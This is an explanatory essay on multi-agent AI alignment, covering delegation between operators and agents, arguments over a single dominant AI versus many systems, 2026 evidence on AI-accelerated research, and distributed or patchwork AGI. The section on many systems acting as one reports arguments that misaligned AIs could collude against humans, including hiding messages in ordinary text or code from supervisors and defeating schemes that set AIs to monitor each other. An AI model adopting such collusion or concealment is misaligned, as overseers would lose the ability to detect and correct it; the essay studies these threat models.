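# Advanced AI as many interacting agents, and the place of the human operator in alignment

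## Background on AI agents, operators and delegation

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Much of this research starts from the simple case of one AI system and one person, where the problem is to get the system to pursue what the person wants. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda on extinction risk from AI, Critch and Krueger (2020) judged that most technical work on catastrophic risk until then had kept to this case. It is a reasonable place to start, because getting a machine to do what even one person wants is hard in many domains, and a field that cannot do this for one person is unlikely to do it for many.

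Two challenges to this picture have since emerged. First, advanced AI may consist of many interacting systems, so studying any one of them alone would miss what they do together. Second, the picture's account of the human is rather simple. It assumes that people know what they want, can say it, and will notice if they get something else. This second challenge implies that the human and the AI should be analysed together.

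### Basic terms

An *agent*, in what follows, is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by choosing its own actions, usually with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. A *multi-agent system* is several agents whose results depend on what the others do. Ten agents summarising ten unrelated documents do not make one; ten agents bidding in the same auction do. The *operator* is the person or organisation that instructs and supervises an AI system. (Some AI companies use the word more narrowly, for a business customer.)

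*Intent alignment* means that an AI system is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined the term this way in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). In a survey of AI research areas, Critch distinguishes it from *impact alignment*, which requires the system to succeed. An agent that orders the wrong printer paper because it misread a note is intent aligned, even though it failed. An agent that orders the right paper only because its developer earns a commission on that brand is not intent aligned, and its operator may not find out for a long time.

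### The delegation framework

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as *delegation*, in which humans who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. They prefer this word to "alignment" because the meaning of "aligned" is at least roughly clear with one human and one system, but ambiguous with several systems. It could then mean that each system is aligned with its own operator, or that all of them together are aligned with somebody, and a group can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Speaking of "delegation" also keeps the humans as the ones who act, so nobody has to settle whether an AI system has a point of view.

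They then sort cases by the number of humans and AI systems involved, naming the humans first. *Single/single* delegation is one human handing a task to one AI system. *Single/multi* is one human and several systems, *multi/single* is several humans and one system, and *multi/multi* is several of each. "One human" can also be an institution, if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. They concede that determining when a real institution meets that condition is an open research question.

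In every cell, successful delegation depends on three human abilities:

- *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do.
- *Instruction* is the ability to convey to the system what it should do.
- *Control* is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation involving the system, above all when comprehension and instruction have failed.

Critch and Krueger use the analogy of a chief executive, Alice, and her employee, Bob. Alice needs some idea of how Bob works, she needs to explain her wishes so that he understands them, and she needs to be able to cancel his building pass if he starts behaving erratically. She needs this last ability even if Bob means well, because he could still misunderstand badly. Critch and Krueger treat shutdown separately from other instructions, though it could be counted as one, because it has to override all the others.

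All three are abilities of people. A developer can make them easier to exercise, but somebody still has to exercise them, so the challenge about the human side of alignment applies here.

### One purchasing assistant in four arrangements

Suppose the manager of a small clinic uses an AI assistant to buy supplies. She gives it a payment card and tells it to keep the clinic stocked and keep costs down. This is single/single delegation. Before handing over the card, she wants to know how the assistant picks suppliers (comprehension). Her instruction leaves out that she would rather pay double for surgical gloves than run out, so the assistant has to learn this some other way. She has a spending limit and an off switch for control. The question at this stage is whether the assistant is trying to do what she wants, and whether she could tell if it weren't.

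The clinic grows, and she replaces the assistant with a team of AI agents led by an *orchestrator*, an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. The orchestrator directs one agent that watches the stock, one that negotiates and one that pays. She is still the only human, but she is now directing several agents, so this is single/multi.

Critch and Krueger treat a team of AI agents as multiple systems when its units are operationally separate, meaning that they run on physically or virtually separate computing hardware, with dense connections inside each unit and sparse ones between units. Agents that exchange short messages meet this criterion. Treating them as one big agent hides the work of dividing up responsibilities and of balancing each unit's freedom against the functioning of the whole. The usual formal model is the decentralised partially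 observable Markov decision process, in which each unit sees only part of the situation and chooses its own actions, while a single shared score measures how well they all do. Even with a shared score, the units can interfere with each other, as when the negotiating agent wins a bulk discount on an order that the stock agent has just cancelled. The manager therefore needs to know what the group will do, and inspecting the agents one at a time may not reveal it.

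Control also changes with many agents, because a shutdown procedure can be safe for each agent but unsafe for all of them together. A hospital can manage when one doctor takes a sick day, but not when they all do on the same day. A partial shutdown can be worse. Critch and Krueger point out that taking off is routine for a pilot unless the air traffic controllers are on strike. In the clinic, the stock agent might stop while the paying agent keeps settling standing orders for goods nobody is counting. Critch and Krueger also ask what it would mean to shut down a system that has already sent a copy of its code to another. In 2020 they described problems of control but offered no research directions for solving them.

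The case changes if the clinic has a board whose members disagree about which gloves to buy. The finance director wants the cheapest, the chief physician wants the best, and a third member wants to buy from local firms. One assistant serves them all, so this is multi/single delegation. The clinic counted as one human when it agreed on what it wanted. The disagreement alone changes the classification, even if the software stays the same.

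"What the operator wants" no longer has a definite meaning, so the new question is whose wishes count, and for how much. Part of the dispute may be about facts. If the physician believes that cheap gloves tear and the finance director doesn't, evidence could help them agree. Where the dispute is about values, or where a factual dispute can't be settled, Critch and Krueger suggest looking for a plan that each member can accept for their own reasons. They also leave open who may order a shutdown. A rule of unanimity could keep a faulty assistant running while the board argues, and a rule that any one member may stop it would let any faction threaten the clinic's supplies to get its way. Privacy is also a problem. A member who suspects the assistant may hesitate to say so if the assistant can read the minutes, yet the assistant may need a model of how the board deliberates to serve it well.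 Critch and Krueger acknowledge that keeping deliberations private conflicts directly with letting the assistant model them.

Finally, other clinics and the glove makers get assistants too, and they all bargain with each other. This is the multi/multi case. Each assistant may be entirely faithful to its own operator. Here it is useful to think about an *equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies where no party gains by changing its own strategy alone.

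Suppose gloves are scarce and two clinics' assistants want the same shipment. Each can offer the list price or bid above it. If both offer the list price, they split the shipment and each clinic gets a benefit of 3. If only one bids higher, its clinic gets the whole shipment and a benefit of 4, while the other gets 0. If both bid higher, they split the shipment but pay much more for it, and each clinic gets 1. Each assistant does better by bidding higher whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both bid higher and each clinic gets 1. This outcome is an equilibrium, although both clinics would prefer to get 3 each. Neither assistant has misunderstood or disobeyed anybody. The bidding may also harm a clinic that took no part in it and now finds no gloves for sale. This harm is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision.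 The new question is who is responsible for a result that no operator chose.

Understanding the assistants is also harder here, because the one a clinic most needs to understand may belong to a competitor who would rather keep it private. Unlike people, though, programs can show each other their code, which can let them reach cooperative outcomes that closed programs cannot. Critch and Krueger describe a *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program, the programs can read each other's code, and no player wants to switch programs after seeing the other's. Two clinics' assistants that were open to each other might both hold to the list price. The glove makers' assistants might equally hold to a high price, and a human buyer, who has no code to show, could be shut out of deals that depend on this kind of trust.

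Critch and Krueger expect that soon after single/single delegation (one person delegating to one AI system) works for powerful AI, it will turn into multi/multi delegation (many people delegating to many systems). They call this the multiplicity thesis.

Their four cells count humans and systems but don't record who delegates to whom. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, adds two cases: an AI agent delegating to another AI agent, as the clinic's orchestrator does, and an AI agent delegating to a human. Ride-hailing companies already do something like the second when their software assigns trips to drivers. The paper defines delegation more strictly than splitting up a task, because delegating also passes on authority, responsibility and accountability for the result. This becomes difficult in a chain where A instructs B and B instructs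 C. If each agent carries out any request that breaks no explicit rule, a small misreading of what the human meant can pass all the way down unquestioned. Tomašev and colleagues make the fairly safe forecast that agents will interact with each other far more in future, based on the growing number of deployed agents and on work on markets for them.

### Three claims about a world of many agents

People who argue that the future holds many AI systems often conflate three claims. The first is that many agents will exist. The second is that artificial general intelligence (*AGI*), a system or group of systems that can do the range of tasks people routinely do, will be a combination of agents, none of which can do so alone. The third is that no single actor will dominate.

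The last distinction, between unipolar and multipolar futures, is the only one about power. A future is *unipolar* if one system or actor dominates it and *multipolar* if none does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed both in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines the multipolar case as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. The unipolar case draws on the older idea of a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control such matters as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. It could even form without a ruler, if everyone came to hold fundamentally the same values. Bostrom adds that a singleton may contain an enormous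 variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. A world with many agents can therefore still be unipolar.

Three imagined futures show that the claims come apart. In each of them exactly one claim is true.

| Imagined future | Many agents exist | General capability comes from a combination | No single actor dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs millions of copies of a system that is general by itself, and no rival or government can challenge it | Yes | No | No |
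| One government runs the only advanced AI, a dozen specialist agents that are general only as a team | No | Yes | No |
| Three rival powers each keep one system that is general by itself | No | No | Yes |

The middle row needs a small qualification, because general capability cannot come from a combination of agents in a world that has only one. But a dozen agents in one building would be enough for a combination, and people who predict many agents usually have in mind an economy full of them.

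The distinction matters because people often use evidence for one claim to support another. A rise in the number of deployed agents supports the claim that many will exist, but it is little evidence of whether each could do general work alone, and almost none of who will own them.

Researchers draw four competing conclusions. Some hold that one dominant system is still the case to prepare for. Some expect general intelligence to come from many systems together, as a "patchwork AGI". Others argue that AI systems aligned one by one can still fail together. A fourth group wants an explicit model of the human operator, for instance in "assistance games", where a human and an AI share a goal that only the human knows. They disagree on three questions of fact: whether advanced capability sits in one system or in many, whether a group of safe agents is itself safe, and whether human operators can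 do what is expected of them.

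## The case for preparing for one dominant system

People who favor preparing for one dominant system can accept that the world will contain many AI systems. They claim that one system, or one developer's systems, will at some point be so far ahead that the others stop mattering, and that what happens next will depend on the leading system's goals. There is reason to prepare for this even if it is fairly unlikely, because a takeover by one system could be permanent.

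### The argument from a widening lead

Proponents argue that when AI improves AI research, the developer with the best AI extends its lead. If the lead becomes wide enough, that developer can overrule everybody else. Nobody can then correct the leading system, so its goals determine the outcome.

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with popularising the term *recursive self-improvement* for this loop. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) describes the standard reason to expect an AI to improve itself, which is that greater capability helps with almost any goal. Salib thinks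 self-improvement is much less likely than this suggests, because an AI with goals of its own would also face an alignment problem if it built a more capable successor that might not share them. But an AI's reluctance to improve itself offers little reassurance while companies are the ones ordering the improvements.

A company's lead can widen even if its competitor doesn't slow down. Suppose two companies follow the same path and one is six months behind. The gap between them is the progress the leader made in the last six months. If the leader's AI doubles the pace of its research, those six months contain a year of progress at the old rate, and the follower is twice as far behind.

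In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether anybody gets one depends largely on the speed of the *takeoff*, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Two projects are unlikely to go through takeoff at the same time if it lasts days, but if it lasts decades, many probably will, and there may not be a dominant one.

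Yudkowsky's claim about goals is part of a broader case, which he and Rohin Shah, a fellow AI safety researcher, discussed in the final log of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. According to Shah's summary of that case, people will keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either the world is destroyed, or somebody uses the system for a *pivotal act*, an intervention large enough to stop any careless actor from destroying the world later. A plan with that much effect has to come from a system that forecasts consequences, looks for obstacles and finds ways around them. Developers select systems for planning well, but that selection doesn't determine what the plans are for. Most goals also give a system reason to survive and gain power.

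Yudkowsky objected to the label "main argument" because he had tailored these answers to one person's questions. He also objected to the suggestion that constraining an AI's goals was the only way to avoid catastrophe, but he still expected catastrophe by default. Even in the hopeful scenario, one system decides the outcome, because one is enough to carry out a pivotal act.

### The dispute over gradual change

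Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, was asking the questions. He suggested that people might save the world with systems less general or less agentic than the ones Yudkowsky feared, for instance by having them do alignment research. Yudkowsky answered that the power of the work itself would make such systems dangerous, however they did it. He compared asking for systems that are weak enough to be safe but can do world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water".

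Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that high-impact planning is the frightening part, but expected AI to get there gradually, as shallow rules of thumb became less shallow. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Much of the case for one dominant system depends on who is right. If change is gradual, systems good enough to help with safety will exist before any that could take over, and a rival slightly behind the leader will have a system only slightly worse. Shah also expected people to coordinate somewhat to avoid the riskiest uses, and Ngo was more hopeful about coordination than Yudkowsky was.

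Yudkowsky's general complaint was that optimists are vague about what their AI will do. He said they picture it designing molecular machines when asked how powerful it will be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. This seems a fair criticism of some optimists, but the argument for dominance is also vague about how being far ahead in AI would lead to control over countries that have armies.

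Gradual change may also be less reassuring than it sounds. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo told the podcast host Filan that he expected a noticeable ramp-up to AGI but couldn't say whether it would take more than a couple of years. Governments took decades to take global warming seriously and months or years to adjust to the coronavirus, so a two-year takeoff would be sudden for them even if engineers considered it gradual.

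### What the evidence of 2026 shows

In 2021 all this was about machines that did not exist. By late 2026 researchers could measure some of AI's effect on AI research, mainly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's AI research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The ratings come from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic conceded that there is no standard method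 and that using AI to grade AI-generated work carries risks. The share of work that Claude leads is also a poor guide to how fast the research moves, because the remaining work may set the pace.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research rose quickly. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic thought AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff.

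METR, as quoted by thezvi, judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in.

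On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models. In a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it didn't consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold.

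Outsiders can check only some of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Some of the other numbers are hard to reconcile. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as usual, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge per day to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the code was as good as before. He notes that colleagues disagree. If people are twelve times as productive while the models improve only twice as fast, something must be preventing most of the productivity gain from speeding up model improvement, perhaps the computing power needed for experiments. Alternatively, the staff may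 be overestimating their productivity, as people often do.

A doubled pace is also not yet an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up by itself, with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and in their model it depends on three quantities:

- *The return to research* is how much extra research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model of a given ability needs less computing power to train. They put it at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.
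- *The effect of efficiency on capability* is about 6.5. In practice, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- *The effect of capability on research* is how much one more point on that index raises research productivity. This is the hardest to measure.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three factors exceeds 1. If the first two are 1 and 6.5, each additional point of capability has to raise research productivity by about 15% to reach that threshold. A rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%, which makes the product about 0.6. Below 1, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers and computing power.

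Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, though they add that it seems to be getting stronger. Their paper predates METR's report, but the doubling described there doesn't contradict it, because Anthropic could double its pace while the product was below 1, as long as outside inputs were still growing. In a separate note, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) list the bottlenecks that could stall an acceleration and don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

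The most extreme version, in which growth heads for infinity at a finite date, looks harder to reach. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that it requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. But a few years of growth that is merely faster than exponential might be enough for a decisive advantage, and *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

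All of this bears on whether AI speeds up AI research, but the argument also requires that one developer speeds up and the others don't. There is some support for this. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration are unreleased, so competitors can't use them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions partly by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. But METR examined only one company, so its findings don't show whether others are speeding up too. OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and if several companies accelerate together, none of them pulls ahead. The argument therefore depends at least as much on how fast capability spreads among developers as on how fast the leader is going.

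None of this measures strategic advantage, either. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and show that the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. A company whose AI was superb at making training cheaper would have a large commercial lead, but it would still be far from able to overrule the United States.

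### Many systems that amount to one

Suppose that no developer pulls ahead. The case for preparing for one dominant system could survive this, because many systems might act as one.

Copies are the simplest example. A trained model is easy to copy, so the first AGI would probably soon become many, all with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and presumably the same goals. Ngo told Filan that the copies will be aligned if the first AGI is and misaligned if it isn't, so having many of them adds little safety. I expect this to depend on the goal.

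Copies of an AI system can cooperate if they share a goal for how the world should be, since it doesn't matter which copy achieves it, but they may compete for the same computers if each copy's goal is to keep itself running.

Different systems with different goals look more promising for humans. One proposal is to play them off against each other, for instance by having each supervise the others and rewarding it for reporting misconduct. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that this would fail, because the systems could reach a deal with each other more easily than with people. He gives several routes to such a deal:

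- *Similar reasoning.* Superintelligent systems would converge on the same good ways of thinking, so each could predict the others by examining itself. Each would see that if it chose to conspire, the others would too, and no message need pass between them. Two criminals who know each other well can likewise invent matching alibis in separate cells.
- *A joint successor.* Systems that could write down their own values precisely could build a new agent that pursued a weighted mixture of them, and hand it all their resources. People couldn't sign this treaty, because they can't specify their own values or check whether a program holds them.
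- *Hidden messages.* Systems that can communicate at all could hide messages in ordinary text or code that human supervisors wouldn't notice.
- *Faster negotiation.* Systems that talk to each other constantly will revise their bargains many times between meetings with humans.

Ruthenis relies most on faster negotiation, which needs no exotic theory. He imagines a tribe that offers to help one of two rival colonial powers against the other. The offer is good, and the power seriously considers it. But the two powers meet far more often than either meets the tribe. Each uses the offer as leverage, the rival responds with a better one, and eventually they divide the territory between them, despite hating each other throughout.

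The obvious weakness is trust, because a joint successor is safe for its makers only if each can verify what the others are putting into it. Ruthenis concedes that each might try to sabotage the project in its own favour, but he expects superintelligent systems to solve this problem, as human states sometimes do with treaties. He may be right about superintelligence, but this gives little reason to expect the same of systems that are dangerous and still unable to read one another's goals. Playing such systems off against one another could work for a while.

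One reader doubts that the sides would form this way. Their reply to the LessWrong post *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* suggests that partially aligned systems would form a coalition around humanity, the one thing they all partly care about, and that misaligned systems would form another in response. This could not happen in Ruthenis's scenario, which assumes that no system is even partially aligned.

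A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the economics of war to argue that AI systems might prefer to compromise with people, because fighting usually leaves rational parties worse off than trading, whatever their values. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue similarly that agents with power over each other often settle into something other than conquest. Both arguments hold only if humans keep enough power, and the one about war also requires well-informed parties who can negotiate successfully. Ruthenis claims that humans would be bad at such negotiation, so the disagreement is largely about how long people would remain worth bargaining with.

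### When work on many agents would be unnecessary

This view makes multi-agent research unnecessary only if one developer gains a decisive lead before systems from different developers can do serious harm by interacting with each other. The evidence from 2026 makes a runaway lead more plausible than it seemed in 2021, but it doesn't show one company pulling ahead of the others.

The winner would also have to behave like a single agent internally. According to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. A developer that reached dominance this way would be running a very large multi-agent system, and Ngo's point about copies would have to hold for the group's behavior as well as for each copy's goals. Ngo thinks that many agents make things harder, and that researchers should get guarantees about one system first and work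 outwards from there.

If no developer wins outright, the case for preparing for one dominant system requires the systems to ally, as Ruthenis predicts. That is a prediction about how agents with different goals bargain, what they can verify and when they betray each other. Anyone who sets multi-agent research aside because they expect the systems to act as one therefore assumes an answer to one of the field's open questions.

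## The case that general intelligence will come from many systems together

Some researchers think general capability could appear first in a group of AI systems, none of which has it alone, much as a hospital can treat nearly any illness although none of its doctors can. People who prepare for one dominant system usually expect a company to train a single model that can do the full range of human tasks, with copies and deals between systems coming later. If general capability appears in a group first, a developer could test every member, find nothing alarming, and still miss what the group can do.

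The idea has changed considerably since 2019, mostly because language models can do a much wider range of tasks than its best-known early proponent expected.

### General intelligence as a set of services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offered an alternative to Bostrom's picture of a single superintelligent agent. Drexler started from what people use AI systems for. He used *service* to mean a task that a system performs for a client, who can be a person or another program. Translating a letter is a service, and so is recognising pedestrians for the program that steers a car.

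Drexler argues that services can add up to general intelligence. General intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and for AI that people build to be useful, a new capability is a new service. So a collection of AI systems that can develop any new service somebody asks for has general intelligence, even if no single system in it does. He calls this *Comprehensive AI Services* (CAIS), and he intends "comprehensive" to mean the same as "general" in AGI.

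Suppose a clinic wants software that spots a rare bone disease in X-rays. One AI service talks to the doctors and works out what they need. Others choose a design, train a model on old scans, test it and watch for errors once the clinic is using it. No single system needs to be able to both build software and read X-rays.

Drexler suggests picturing all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a patch of the space, and a broad service covers a large patch. A request that falls in a gap goes to a slower service that uses more resources and builds what is missing. He thinks engineers could build something like this. Neural networks already turn images, sentences and products into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that act as positions in a space with tens to thousands of dimensions. A common measure of their closeness is cosine similarity, which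 scales two embeddings to length 1, multiplies them number by number, and adds up the products. The result is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 for most random pairs. If developers trained the embeddings of tasks and services together, the service nearest to a task would probably do it well. Alibaba was already using a similar method to recommend products, across billions of items and customers. With good enough matching, a system made up entirely of narrow services can handle a very broad range of tasks.

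Drexler's account includes agents as one product among others, but he rejects the idea that rapid progress needs an agent that improves itself. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, writing benchmarks and searching for better network designs, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. The feedback loop that Good described could therefore run through many separate systems, with stable programs building other stable programs. A self-improving general agent would have to combine all the same functions in a single system, so Drexler sees little practical reason to build one. He concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, and that somebody will probably build an AGI agent unless others prevent it. He hopes that highly capable security services will exist by then to contain it.

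### The objection that tools become agents

The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the report on Slate Star Codex, thought much of this was common sense in hindsight but reached no firm conclusion. He wondered whether some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, need the kind of common sense that people get from knowing thousands of domains. He understood Drexler to answer that a system with such broad knowledge can still be a service. Alexander also observed that if services perform worse than an agent would, people will eventually feel pressure to build the agent.

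Gwern makes this case at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing against a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that AGI could be a "tool" that gives answers and leaves people to act on them. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one, and has no reason to trick anyone into taking it.

The economic part of the objection is that people want results more than advice. A driver wants to arrive, and good directions are only a substitute. Humans also slow things down. If a person takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed, a limit that a competitor can avoid by removing the person.

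Gwern also argues that an AI which chooses its own actions will think better, because it can decide which data to study, which parts of a problem deserve more computation, and when to look something up. Statisticians see the same effect in experiments, where a trial that adapts as results come in can often stop with a fraction of the sample a fixed trial would need. There is also a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, and better wherever acting helps, because it can always refrain from acting and just answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and it leaves out how much harm an agent's mistakes might do.

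*Tools want to become agents* makes a weaker argument for the same conclusion. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan their resources allow, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are already building agents deliberately because their users want them.

This is a serious problem for anybody who hoped that AI would stay safe by staying passive, but a smaller one for the claim that general intelligence will come from many systems. Drexler expected people to want AI that plans and acts, and his services include agents with limited tasks. Gwern gives good reasons to think that most services will turn into agents, but not that one agent should do everything. If every service became an agent, the economy's abilities would still be spread over many systems,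 though that economy would be much less reassuring than the one in the 2019 report.

### What language models changed

Drexler had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, so the breadth of language models was a bigger surprise. Within a few years, one model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. After GPT-4 appeared, he conceded that this had considerably weakened, though not quite defeated, his argument that combining every function in one system would be too complex. He also thought that general agents looked easier to build than he had expected, and that somebody would probably build them.

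He still believed that his abstract model fitted the world quite well. Developers adapt a general model to a particular job through instructions or *fine-tuning* (further training on examples of that job), and the specialised version is often cheaper and more reliable. On this account, generality makes specialisation easier. AI was also contributing to AI development roughly as he had predicted. Language models were producing training data and feedback for other language models, but no system was rewriting itself. He also knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable, or safer, than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents.

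This is partly right, but it changes the claim. In 2019, the services together had an ability that none of them had alone. If one model can play all the roles, that model has the general ability, and dividing up the work is only a way to use it cheaply and safely. Defending the original claim requires pointing to something the single model still can't do.

### Groups whose members are already general

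Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, asks what happens if the members of a group are already general. Copies of a first AGI, for example, would get more done if they shared what they learned. Following Bostrom's usage, he calls a group that cooperates this way a *collective AGI*. He compares it to humanity as chimpanzees see it. Taking over the world needed millions of humans who passed on their knowledge over generations, because no single human was clever enough to do it.

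Unlike Drexler's services, the members of such a collective are similar to one another, can swap jobs and may have large goals of their own. A collective also differs from one AGI with many internal modules. A developer trains the modules together towards a single objective (*end-to-end* training), whereas the members of a collective cooperate because it suits each of them.

Ngo compares a collective with a single AGI that can do the same amount of intellectual work, and neither is clearly better. People may find a collective easier to understand, because its members have to share information in a common language, while the modules of a single AGI can develop private ways of communicating. Limiting how much the members can send might help further. Donald Hobson, commenting on the essay, was less sure, because tighter limits will lead the members to compress their messages more, and well-compressed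 data looks like noise to anybody who can't decompress it.

A collective can reorganise itself more easily than a single system can, but developers may find it harder to retrain. If they reward the whole group for its joint result, a member that starts learning a new skill may get in the others' way at first, which lowers the reward and teaches that member to stop trying. Members with different goals may restrain each other, or competition between them may push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour.

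Ngo also gives one of the better arguments against distributed intelligence. He argues that parts work together more efficiently when an optimiser has fitted them to each other, and therefore thinks a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating. Drexler had argued that knowledge comes in clusters. A chemical company needs both organic chemistry and financial management, but the chemist and the accountant have little to tell each other from day to day, so combining their knowledge in one mind would gain little. Both can be right, because the larger brain should do better when every part of a problem affects every other part, while two specialists should lose little when the job divides into separate parts. Researchers can test this by giving the same tasks to teams of agents and to single models.

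Hobson also doubted that there is always a real distinction between one AI and many. He suggested imagining cutting every cable between two sets of computers. If both sides keep working towards goals, it makes sense to call them separate systems. But he expected many real cases to be ambiguous, and copies of one network with different memories seem likely to be among them.

Wei Dai, another commenter on the essay, asked what it meant to call one kind of AGI "safer" than another. Ngo answered that the main arguments for expecting AGI to be dangerous rely on properties such as agency, unbounded goals and opacity, so an AGI with less of them should be safer. Wei Dai replied that there are many separate routes to a bad outcome, and that at best a few specific designs are both feasible and safe. If so, making a dangerous design less agentic may not make it safe.

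Ngo answered that most of these routes had received far too little scrutiny to deserve much credence. Wei Dai compared this reasoning to that of someone before the nuclear age who worries only about bombs that might ignite the atmosphere, because nobody has worked out the other dangers as thoroughly. They didn't reach agreement. Wei Dai's argument is a reason not to welcome distributed AGI as the safe option, though it doesn't make distributed AGI less likely. Ngo concluded that if the training is the same, it is unclear which kind of AGI people should prefer.

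### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the *patchwork AGI hypothesis*, that AGI may first appear as a network of agents with complementary skills, none of which is an AGI alone. Many of these agents would be built on language models. Tomašev and his colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, call the hypothesis highly plausible and say safety research has neglected it. They don't rule out that a single AGI comes first.

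The process starts with uneven skills. A model may reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Developers add to the unevenness by giving each agent particular tools, such as a search engine or the ability to run code, and *scaffolding*, the software around the model that determines which steps it takes and in what order. For example, scaffolding designed for tax returns makes an agent better at preparing them but may make it worse at other tasks.

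Specialist agents need to communicate to be useful to each other. Developers have therefore written shared protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers exchange tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

An orchestrator can then send each part of a job to the agent best equipped for it. Their example is a financial analysis report:

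1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and corporate filings.
2. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can produce a financial analysis, and none of the four agents could do so alone.

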